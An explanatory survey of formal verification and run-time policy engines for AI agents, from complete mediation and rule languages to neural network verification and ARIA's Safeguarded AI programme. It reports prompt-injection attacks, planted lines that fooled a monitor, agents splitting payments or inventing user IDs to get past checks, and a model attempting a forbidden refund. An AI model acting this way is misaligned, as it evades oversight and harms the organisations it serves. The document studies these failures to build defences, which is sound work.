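Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike one based on training, does not weaken as models improve. This is true of the theorem, because the proof already covers every request, including any that a more capable model might come up with. The abstract in their ICML 2026 listing refers to "every possible AI output", while the full paper refers to every typed action. The paper's wording is more accurate, because unverified code first has to turn the output into an action.

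The theorem's assumptions can become less likely to hold as models improve. Complete mediation requires that the agent has no other way to affect the world, and a more capable agent is better at finding one. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that could give a program extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend a sandbox to contain such flaws, but they rank a sandbox's guarantee as "empirical", the weakest of their three levels. In a real deployment, the theorem's guarantee, which is at the strongest level, therefore depends on the sandbox working.

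They are still right that the remaining gaps are in ordinary software. An engineer who finds a forgotten password or a faulty line of code can fix it, and the flaw won't return with the next model. Nobody can yet fix a tendency in a model's weights with similar confidence.

Complete mediation is fairly easy to arrange when an effect requires a credential. *Proof of Execution* gets a complete record of effects by giving credentials only to the component that carries out the actions, much as only the payment program holds the bank key. Files and network connections often need no key, so a sandbox has to block routes that bypass that component. The agent framework's own controls are no substitute for this. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that stop and approval controls in six popular frameworks didn't reliably hold back actions. Khan built a verified external gate to fix this, but it also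 works only if every action goes through it.

An interface can also satisfy complete mediation and still guarantee almost nothing. Suppose the manufacturer adds an action `run(command)` that passes any text to the computer's command line. Every effect of the command goes through the verified interface, as the theorem requires. But the policy can be applied only to the text, and by Rice's theorem there is no general method for working out what an arbitrary program will do. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that if the policy permits `run` in general, it permits whatever the command line can do.

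PocketFlow's list of permitted tools has the same weakness, because the policy checks only that a tool is on the list. A list containing only "python" would let the agent do nearly anything Python can do on that machine.

The manufacturer can replace the shell with a few narrow actions, such as "read this invoice" and "request this payment". This makes the agent less flexible, and someone has to predict what it will need. *L3M* (2026) describes a compromise in which an agent may write its own tools as programs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The surrounding software checks each program when loading it, and the new tool can access only what the agent already could. An agent without a bank credential could automate its invoice checks but still couldn't make a payment.

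### Two payments of $6,000

Even if every trusted part works perfectly, the agent can split an unsigned payment of $12,000 into $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon. Each payment is below $10,000, so each step satisfies Π<sub>A</sub>, and the theorem applies to both. No human reviews the spending, although the manufacturer wanted a human to review large amounts.

A proof cannot find this fault, because the program does exactly what the policy requires. Klein and colleagues concede that, as a cynic might say, a verified program has precisely the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is shorter and simpler to think about. seL4's specification was a third of the size of its C code. Rule A, however, is wrong even though its specification is a single line.

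The agent may split the payment simply because old records show that small payments go through faster. Kekatos and colleagues point out that planted text can also lead it to make a series of calls that each look ordinary but together cause harm.

A running total for each supplier would catch these two payments. Let *T<sub>k</sub>*(*s*) be the total of unsigned payments to supplier *k* in the last 30 days:

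$$e=\mathrm{Paid}(k,n,x)\ \wedge\ T_k(s)+x>10{,}000\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Signed}(a,k,n,x)$$

The morning payment brings the total to $6,000. The afternoon payment would bring it to $12,000, so it needs a signature. The new rule also affects a reliable supplier who receives $3,000 a week, since the fourth payment now requires approval. The agent can still avoid the rule by waiting 31 days between payments, or by sending the money to two accounts that belong to the same supplier. To detect the use of two accounts, the program needs to know who owns each one. Kekatos and colleagues found with recorded agent runs that the value of such checks depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express.

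A fixed budget for the whole task avoids some of these problems. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an agent to submit a proof with each action, showing that the action keeps within the agreed terms. In their example, a travel agent may commit at most 2,000 euros for a trip, including fees. Only the total is limited, so the agent gains nothing by splitting a payment. The checker doesn't have to trust the agent's proof because it can check the proof itself, which is much easier than finding one. But a purchasing department has no natural total for an open-ended job, and Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't repair a badly written agreement.

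Another partial remedy is to state the purpose separately from the detailed rules. *Tether* (2026) does this for policies that govern agents at run time. Whoever writes the policy states an aim, and a language model tries to write a Lean proof that the rules achieve it over runs of any length. Here the aim could be that no supplier receives more than $10,000 in 30 days without a signature. The original Rule A does not achieve this, since the two payments of $6,000 are a counterexample, so the proof attempt would fail. That failure would give the manufacturer a reason to recheck the rule, provided that someone had thought to state the aim.

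## How well do formal rules work on agents at run time?

A policy engine is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against explicit rules. Developers can prove that the engine applies its rules correctly, but they have to test it with agents to measure how much harm the rules prevent and how much useful work they still allow.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

An agent proposes an action by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system whose engine examines each call before the tool runs:

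1. The engine checks the call's arguments, for example that a payment is a positive amount.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and tests every rule on the result.
3. If a rule fails, it blocks the call and tells the agent why. Otherwise the tool runs.
4. It compares the tool's result with the tool's description. If they disagree, it stops the task, because it can no longer rely on the description.

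Rule B depends on what the agent has read, so the engine needs the record. Kekatos and colleagues write rules of this kind in metric first-order temporal logic, a notation for statements about events in time. In that notation, Rule B is:

$$\square\ \forall r.\ \Big(\big(\mathrm{send}(r)\ \wedge\ \blacklozenge\,\exists f.\ \mathrm{readCustomerFile}(f)\big)\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{approved}(r)\Big)$$

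The square means "at every step" and the black diamond means "now or at some earlier step". Under the rule, if the agent sends a message to *r* and has ever read a customer file *f*, then *r* must be an approved address. Suppose the agent reads a customer file at 9:00 and proposes a message to an unapproved address at 9:05. The condition before the arrow is true and the one after it is false, so the engine blocks the message.

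This is the same rule as the two-state security automaton, but nobody has to draw the automaton, because a general-purpose monitor such as MonPoly takes the formula and tracks the relevant events. The logic can also limit how far back the monitor checks, which Rule A needs if approvals expire. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that data may leave only within 24 hours of consent. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one at 48 hours. They wrote the test logs themselves, so the test shows what the notation can express but doesn't measure how often real agents break such rules.

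### From single actions to whole plans

AgentSpec, a rule language from 2025, works mainly on single actions. Each rule has a trigger (such as a payment), a condition to test and a response (such as blocking the call). This is enough to enforce Rule A if the signature comes with the payment. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec takes milliseconds per rule. In its developers' tests, it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents controlling a physical or simulated body.

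*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. In one example, a shop's agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by e-mail address, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks ownership by querying the shop's data, because the record of the agent's calls may not show who owns the order.

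While the model is still writing the call, Agent-C turns the rule and the record into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that determines whether the formula can be true. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different continuation. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C requests a whole new call from their models.

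In Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a language model writes the policy as a Python function *p*, together with conditions on its inputs and results. A verification tool then tries to prove:

$$\{C_{\mathrm{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\mathrm{post}}\}$$

This means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold when the function starts, the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> hold when it ends. For Rule A, *C*<sub>post</sub> would require the answer "deny" for every unsigned payment above $10,000. But at run time, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. If the model reads $12,000 as $1,200, the proven function allows the payment. Taking the amount directly from the structured payment call is safer.

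CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tracks where data comes from. One model turns the user's request into a short program. Another model extracts information from untrusted text, such as invoices, but can't call tools. The interpreter that runs the program labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. A sentence in an invoice therefore can't add a payment to the program. It can still supply a false account number, so the policy must refuse to pay an account whose number comes only from an invoice.

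These engines work best when a call makes its effects clear, but a command such as `python report.py` doesn't show what the script will do. *Tether* presents a way to control such commands. The engine runs each one in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It infers simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" from this record. If the policy allows them all, the engine makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

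Tether also tracks confidentiality labels, and it labels files separately from the agent. If the agent copies a customer file into `draft.txt`, the draft inherits the file's label but the agent doesn't, because the customer data never enters the text that the model reads. The agent can therefore back up a customer file and still write to new suppliers.

Soteria checks a whole plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes the plan as a chart of steps with conditions on the branches. Dafny, the proof checker that Moon and Varshney used, then tests whether every call meets its tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path obeys the rules. For a call to tool *a* with arguments *v*, the first test is:

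$$\Sigma(s)\ \wedge\ g\ \Rightarrow\ P_a(v)$$

Here Σ(*s*) is everything known when the plan reaches step *s*, *g* is the condition on the branch, and *P<sub>a</sub>* is what the tool requires. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight booking checks how old the booking is but not whether the passenger has already flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model has up to eight retries to repair it. With a library of verified sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning rounds on airline tasks ended in a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without the library.

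A plan also lets the checker examine steps the agent hasn't taken yet. One of Soteria's rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. An ordinary monitor can't determine at the time of the write whether the agent will read the file back, but Dafny can check that every successful path through the plan contains that step. The agent may depart from the plan, so Soteria still checks each call as the agent makes it and checks at the end for required steps that weren't done.

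### Perfect compliance with which rules?

All four systems below reached 100% on their main measure of safety. The first three rows compare an agent with and without the system. For Agent-C and Soteria, a task counts as completed only if the agent broke no rule.

| System and model | Benchmark | Safety result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ-bench: shop and airline service | Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% | Rose from 71.8% to 75.2% |
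| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agent Security Bench: four kinds of attack | Successful attacks fell from 51.9% to 0% | Rose from 42.1% to 63.3% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-bench: airline service | Compliance rose from 82% to 100% | Rose from 52% to 88% |
| Tether, recorded runs | Two sets of coding and administration tasks | Blocked all 344 attacks within its scope | Not measured; blocked 4.7% of harmless runs |

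Soteria's 100% is close to true by definition, because its monitor blocks any call that would break one of its formulas, and the score counts broken formulas. The figure shows that the software works, but not that the formulas express the airline's policy. A language model drafted the formulas, and people spent a few hours per benchmark checking them. He and colleagues also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while examining the results. That was sensible, but it means the rules were not final before the test. A company might discover the same mistakes only after its agent had started work. The formulas also cover only rules that a program can check in the record of tool calls, which excludes most of Rule C.

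Agent-C's 100% score likewise refers to the benchmark's policies on tool use. The scores without a guardrail are more informative because they show what happens when the policy is only in the model's instructions. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The instructions forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund anyway. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

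VeriGuard's result is weak evidence about the value of proof. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks reached zero before they added the formal proof. They also gave a language model the same information and asked it whether each action was allowed. Like VeriGuard, this guardrail stopped every attack with all four models they tried, but it interfered more with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. On a separate test of web agents, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, and about 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate.

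The 344 attacks within *Tether*'s scope exclude those that use background processes or databases, and those whose harm lies only in the content, such as malicious code written into a file the agent may edit. By the paper's count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a reader who understands the content. The Google-led team also refined its 24 rules on runs from the same benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would work against new kinds of attack.

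The comparison with a language-model monitor is still useful. The team gave the same policy to Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a model to judge each command. Auto Mode caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, slightly fewer than Tether blocked. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which Tether finds by running the script.

Tether's conservative tracking also causes false alarms. If a program reads one file and then writes another, the engine treats data as having passed between them. A search through all files opens the secret ones, so the engine counts the agent as having read them. Such searches accounted for 17 of the 74 harmless runs the engine blocked. The recording tool slowed the experiments considerably, and the prototype can inspect encrypted web traffic only for simulated sites.

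In a further test, another model tried to get past Tether on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the team closed gaps, such as a failure to track second names for the same file. Ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain, but each repair removed a known cause of failure, which is harder to do by rewording a monitoring model's instructions.

AgentSpec's results can vary a lot depending on who runs the test. In the Soteria experiments, agents with AgentSpec complied in 46.5% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Kamath and colleagues measured average compliance of 82.3% with open models, up from 37.8% without a guardrail. Both groups were testing a competitor to their own system, so the low scores may partly reflect how well they wrote AgentSpec's rules.

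### The verifier tax

Blocking an unsafe call doesn't complete the task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which the guardrail stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This loss is called the verifier tax. Some agents invented user IDs to get past an identity check, and others found a different unsafe route after a block. The purchasing agent could likewise make up an approval number, so Rule A needs a signature that the engine can verify.

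The 5% figure comes from a single study, which Dantas and colleagues say needs independent replication. The Soteria experiments offer some support for the broader point. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark tested, none of the three competing guardrails led to more safely completed tasks than no guardrail.

How large the tax is depends on what the engine does after it finds a violation. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses on Agent Security Bench with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

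| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain, and block the suspicious tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

The last response did as well as an undefended agent that nobody attacked, which completed 61.7% of its tasks. An agent apparently needs to know why a call failed. But a manipulated agent also learns from the explanation where the limits are, so the rules must hold even against someone who knows them. Agent-C instead keeps the agent from getting stuck by making the model produce a permitted call in place of the forbidden one.

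Soteria tries to reduce the verifier tax by giving a blocked agent a verified plan, which shows the steps it can still take. According to He and colleagues, Soteria's agents safely completed an average of 46.9% of tasks across the twelve combinations, about 1.7 times the 27.5% average for the best alternative in each combination.

It is less clear that the verification produces this gain. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

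| Parts in use | Safe completions, GPT-5.4-mini | Safe completions, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| Plus verification | 46% | 32% |
| Plus verified sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| Plus the run-time monitor | 60% | 62% |

The monitor brought the largest improvement with both models. None of the four configurations combines it with an unverified plan, so a good plan and a monitor might do nearly as well without the proof.

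Soteria also reduced the number of tasks an agent completed overall, though the agent completed more tasks safely. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and command lines, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guardrail completed 30.2% of tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all without a violation. The drop in total completions doesn't fit the paper's claim that safety and usefulness need not be traded off.

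With Opus, Soteria's planning raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to about $0.80, because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, one plan was enough, and the cost per task fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Rules that rely on planted text

An engine that checks an agent's history depends on an accurate record of that history. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by running MonPoly on recorded runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo uses planted text to misdirect an agent. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful last step. Five general rules required prior approval for risky types of action: deleting, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out and changing a device's settings.

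The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because a banking agent's normal work includes making payments. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this general can pick out cases for human review but shouldn't block actions automatically.

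Much of the imprecision comes from the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and says nothing more, so the recordings contain no approvals. The rule "no payment without approval" then flags every payment and works no better than a list of forbidden words. In τ-bench, where customers converse with the agent, 52.5% of runs contain an approval before the agent changes anything. A manufacturer that already collects signatures for Rule A could therefore expect fewer false alarms.

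More specific rules also help. Kekatos and colleagues tried flagging a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account data. In the banking tasks, false alarms from the payment rule fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 harmless GPT-4o runs, but the reduction also appeared across 700 runs from many models.

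This rule had a serious flaw, because the monitor looked for known payees in text that an attacker could influence. The group added one line to each flagged run, formatted like an entry in the account data and naming the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted 94% of the bank transfers it had flagged. The same method worked for 99% of flagged e-mails. The planted line only has to affect the monitor, not the agent.

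The remedy was to count a payee as known only if a lookup that the agent had actually made returned the name. The planted lines then never worked, and detection and false alarms did not change. On runs without planted lines, the two versions of the rule give identical results, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the flaw. The remedy fails if the attacker controls the system that answers the lookup. For Rule B, the engine should take approved addresses from a list that the agent can't edit, never from the messages it reads.

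Because the study used recordings, it can't show how an agent would react to a block, so it can't measure the verifier tax. It does show that rules about actions are of little use when the harm is in what the text means. That is usually the case in R-Judge, a collection that includes many cases of harmful advice and leaked private details, where the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

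### Rules translated from prose

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to turn them into formulas. Language models can do this quickly, but a valid formula may have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The grammar was correct in 96.1% of cases and the meaning in 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and planning problems aren't safety rules, so these figures can't predict how a current model would translate a purchasing policy. But the type of error is easy to reproduce with Rule B:

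$$\square\ \forall r.\ \Big(\big(\mathrm{send}(r)\ \wedge\ \bullet\,\exists f.\ \mathrm{readCustomerFile}(f)\big)\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{approved}(r)\Big)$$

The only change is from the diamond to a black dot, which means "at the previous step". The formula still appears to mean "after reading a customer file, no message to an unapproved address". It blocks a message sent straight after the agent reads the file, so a simple test passes. But if the agent looks at its calendar in between, the message goes out. A reviewer is more likely to notice the mistake by trying longer runs than by reading the formula.

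Other errors come from ambiguous prose. "Approved" in Rule B could mean an address on the purchasing department's list or any address the manufacturer has written to before. VeriGuard prompts the user to resolve such ambiguities, but if no user is available, it uses the interpretation that seems most plausible. A proof could succeed under either reading, so Miculicich and colleagues rely on the user to check the conditions.

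Even a correct formula can fail if the engine misclassifies a tool. Kekatos and colleagues at first searched tool names for "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. The name of the messaging service "Slack" also contains those letters, so unrelated calls counted as approvals. The engine had also classified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting both errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

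He et al. needed only a few hours per benchmark to formalize and check their rules, but a benchmark's policy is short and stable. The work can take far longer for a general-purpose computer. According to *Tether*, security specialists needed around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

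## Can proofs reach the neural network or the physical world?

The proofs about payment programs and policy engines cover only that software. They assume the model may request anything, and they don't track the consequences of an event such as "paid". A proof about the neural network might show that the model never makes a certain bad request, and one about the physical world might show that the permitted actions do no harm.

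### Bounds for a network with two units

A trained network is a known formula, so one can reason about it mathematically. Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Suppose someone wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives something between 0 and 1. The same holds for the other ReLU, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. That range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method ignores that the two units can't both be positive.

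Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem:

- **If *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>2</sub>,** the second unit gives 0 and *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which lies between 0 and 1.
- **If *x*<sub>2</sub> is larger,** the first unit gives 0 and *y* = *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, which also lies between 0 and 1.

The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and the claim holds. One split determined whether both units were on or off here, but in general each unit can be on or off independently of the others, so each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>.

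Modern tools postpone the splitting by using sloping lines as bounds. Write *z* for *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, so:

$$y \ \le\ \frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} = 1$$

The *z* cancels out, which gives the exact upper limit without splitting any unit. In deeper networks the lines lose some precision at each layer, so the tool splits one unit into "on" and "off" cases, calculates new lines for each, and drops every case that the new bounds settle.

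### From collision avoidance to image recognition

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published in 2017, was an early success. They applied it to 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn. Reluplex extended a classic procedure for solving linear inequalities so that it considered a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. One property it checked was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

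Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 30 sets of problems with 553 networks and 3,618 individual questions. The previous round had 25 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool can prove a property, refute it with a counterexample or run out of time, so this selection shows what the organisers asked and not what the tools proved:

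| Task | Parameters in the largest network | Inputs | Property to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice fits the other aircraft's position |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 262,000 | 800 | The estimate stays in range and moves in the right direction |
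| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
| VGG-16 image recognition | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

The number of inputs matters as well as the network's size. Another set includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A tool can cut a two-dimensional input range into small squares and check each one, but it can't do this for an input with 150,000 dimensions.

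For pictures, the usual property is local robustness. If the network gives picture *x* the label *c*, then every picture *x′* that differs from *x* by at most ε in each colour value must get the same label:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f_c(x') > f_j(x')\ \text{ for every other label } j$$

Here *f<sub>j</sub>* is the network's score for label *j*. For the vision transformers, ε is one step on a colour scale of 0 to 255. Each proof covers one picture and its near-identical copies, so even if a tool proves the property for one photograph of a dog, the network may still mislabel another photograph of the same dog.

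Of these networks, the transformers are the most like a language model, since they have the same basic architecture. But they have only two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of pictures correctly. Llama-3.1-8B is about 58 times the size of VGG-16, and size may not be the worst obstacle. Text has no obvious equivalent of ε, because inserting "not" can reverse an instruction, while two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. Someone would also have to write a formula for "a harmful request" before a tool could prove that the model refuses all of them.

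### How far to trust a verifier

A verification tool is part of the trusted computing base, and it can be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. But the organisers generally don't know the correct answers in advance, so if one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organisers require a valid counterexample from the second tool. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample.

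Many tools reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation, so a proof that holds for the formula can fail for the program that runs it. In 2026, the organisers checked counterexamples by running each network in a fixed software version. They accepted counterexamples whose outputs missed the required value by up to 0.0001, but didn't use these borderline cases to penalise another tool's proof.

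A proof that ignores rounding can still apply to a real model, because a property that holds by a wide margin will survive a tiny rounding error. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular software-testing library, goes too far in arguing that such proofs are irrelevant to real models. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, also accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The talk's claim that models with billions of parameters are far too large for these tools is consistent with the sizes of the networks in the competition.

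AI is speeding up development of the tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months using Claude Code. But faster programming doesn't stop the number of cases from doubling, and a bug in a verifier can produce a false proof no matter who wrote the code.

### Bounding the probability of a bad reply

Even a language model that nearly always refuses a request has some chance of complying. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate limits on that chance instead of trying to prove that a bad reply is impossible. Their method needs the model's weights, a prompt, and a program that passes or fails each complete reply, for example by searching it for private e-mail addresses. The quantity of interest is the total probability of the replies that pass:

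$$P = \sum_{s\ \text{passes}} \mu(s)$$

Here μ(*s*) is the probability of reply *s*, which one gets by multiplying the probabilities of its fragments. There are far too many replies to add up, so BEAVER builds a tree of them and always works next on the most probable one that it hasn't settled. At every moment, the following must hold:

$$\text{probability passed so far}\ \le\ P\ \le\ 1 - \text{probability failed so far}$$

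Suppose replies with a total probability of 0.55 have passed and replies with a total of 0.25 have failed. The remaining 0.20 could pass or fail, so *P* lies between 0.55 and 0.75. These limits are certain, unlike an estimate from random samples. Sampling also wastes effort because it keeps drawing the same likely replies. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can check every reply above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

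The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task, each with added instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as "safe" if the model had at least a 90% probability of giving a reply that passed the check, and "risky" if the probability was lower. For Llama-3.3-70B completing computer code, 155 prompts were risky, 25 were safe and 120 were undecided. In the toxic language task, 142 prompts were safe for Qwen3-4B and one was safe for Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt took about two minutes.

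On toxic language, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method while running the model less than a quarter as often, but on computer code it found only 1.2 times as many.

Wadhwa and colleagues also drew prompts at random from a large collection of attacks, which let them generalize statistically to the whole collection. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the attacks aimed at private data give each model a more than 10% chance of revealing an e-mail address from the published Enron archive.

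These certificates are better at showing that a model is unfit than that it is fit. A "safe" prompt may still produce a bad reply one time in ten. If the purchasing agent sent 200 messages a day at that rate, 20 would break the rule. To certify a rate of one in a million, BEAVER would have to check replies that account for all but a millionth of the probability, including a huge number of rare ones. The experiments also capped replies at 16 or 32 fragments, about a sentence or two, and the computation needed rises steeply with length.

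The limits apply only to the exact weights, prompt and sampling settings checked. They also depend on the program that judges the replies, which for toxic language is a neural network with errors of its own. Moon and Varshney contrast such methods with their proof about the surrounding software, which holds however likely the model is to make a bad request.

Wadhwa and colleagues also ran BEAVER on the answers of two models that reason in text first. In the code task, when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. This result is relevant to anyone who judges a model by its written reasoning.

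### Networks that stand in for the world

Some of the competition's problems involve moving machines, so the proof needs a description of their surroundings. One controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures. Nobody has a formula for every picture the camera could take, so the designers connected the controller to a second network that generates pictures from four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. A tool can then check whole ranges of these inputs. But the proof covers only pictures the second network can generate, and a real camera might record a puddle or a shadow that the network never generates.

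Another problem is to prove that a small drone returns to a steady hover. The proof uses a Lyapunov function *V*, a kind of energy that is zero at the hover and positive elsewhere. If *V* falls at every step, the drone keeps getting closer to the hover:

$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t)$$

Calculating the next state *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> requires a model of how the drone moves. In this problem, the model is a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. Even if the proof is correct, the drone may still crash if the network imitates the equations poorly or the wind is stronger than the equations allow for.

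### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues built a general proposal around such descriptions in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their proposal, a world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. In a "gatekeeper" arrangement, the AI may act only if the check succeeds.

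Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Nora Ammann, who now directs it, gives an example of a specification in the programme's thesis of May 2026. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is:

$$P_W(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}) - P_W(\text{harm} \mid \text{do nothing})\ \le\ \delta \quad \text{for every } W \in \mathcal{W}$$

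The set 𝒲 contains several world models because experts may not know which one is right. Suppose an AI proposes to reroute power after a fault, and δ is 0.0002. Two models both predict a 0.0010 chance of a blackout if nothing is done. With the plan, one model predicts 0.0008 and the other 0.0013. The plan fails the check because the second model's increase of 0.0003 is greater than δ.

The AI itself can search for the proof, as with proof-carrying contracts. In Ammann's thesis, this could mean finding a certificate such as a Lyapunov function. But people still have to review the world model and the specification. Dantas and colleagues already call specification the bottleneck for agents that plan and use tools, and a specification for a power grid also has to define harm to people and equipment.

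In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a related case that engineers should design software, chips and machines so that proofs about them are feasible. Omohundro explains in the discussion below Dickson's critical essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), that even an untrusted AI could supply such designs and their proofs. Provably secure hardware could then limit how much computing power an AI uses and control whether it can copy itself.

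Tegmark has also proposed replacing the neural network with code that can be proven correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that has learned to add numbers. An automated method extracts the algorithm as Python code, and the Dafny proof checker confirms that the code adds any two numbers correctly. This works if a short program can express what the network has learned, which is true of addition but may not be true of negotiating with suppliers. Tegmark nevertheless wants a law against human-level general AI that lacks at least quantitative safety limits, similar to the rules for new drugs.

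### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI is the largest test of these ideas described here, with a budget of £59 million. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on such guarantees in April 2025.

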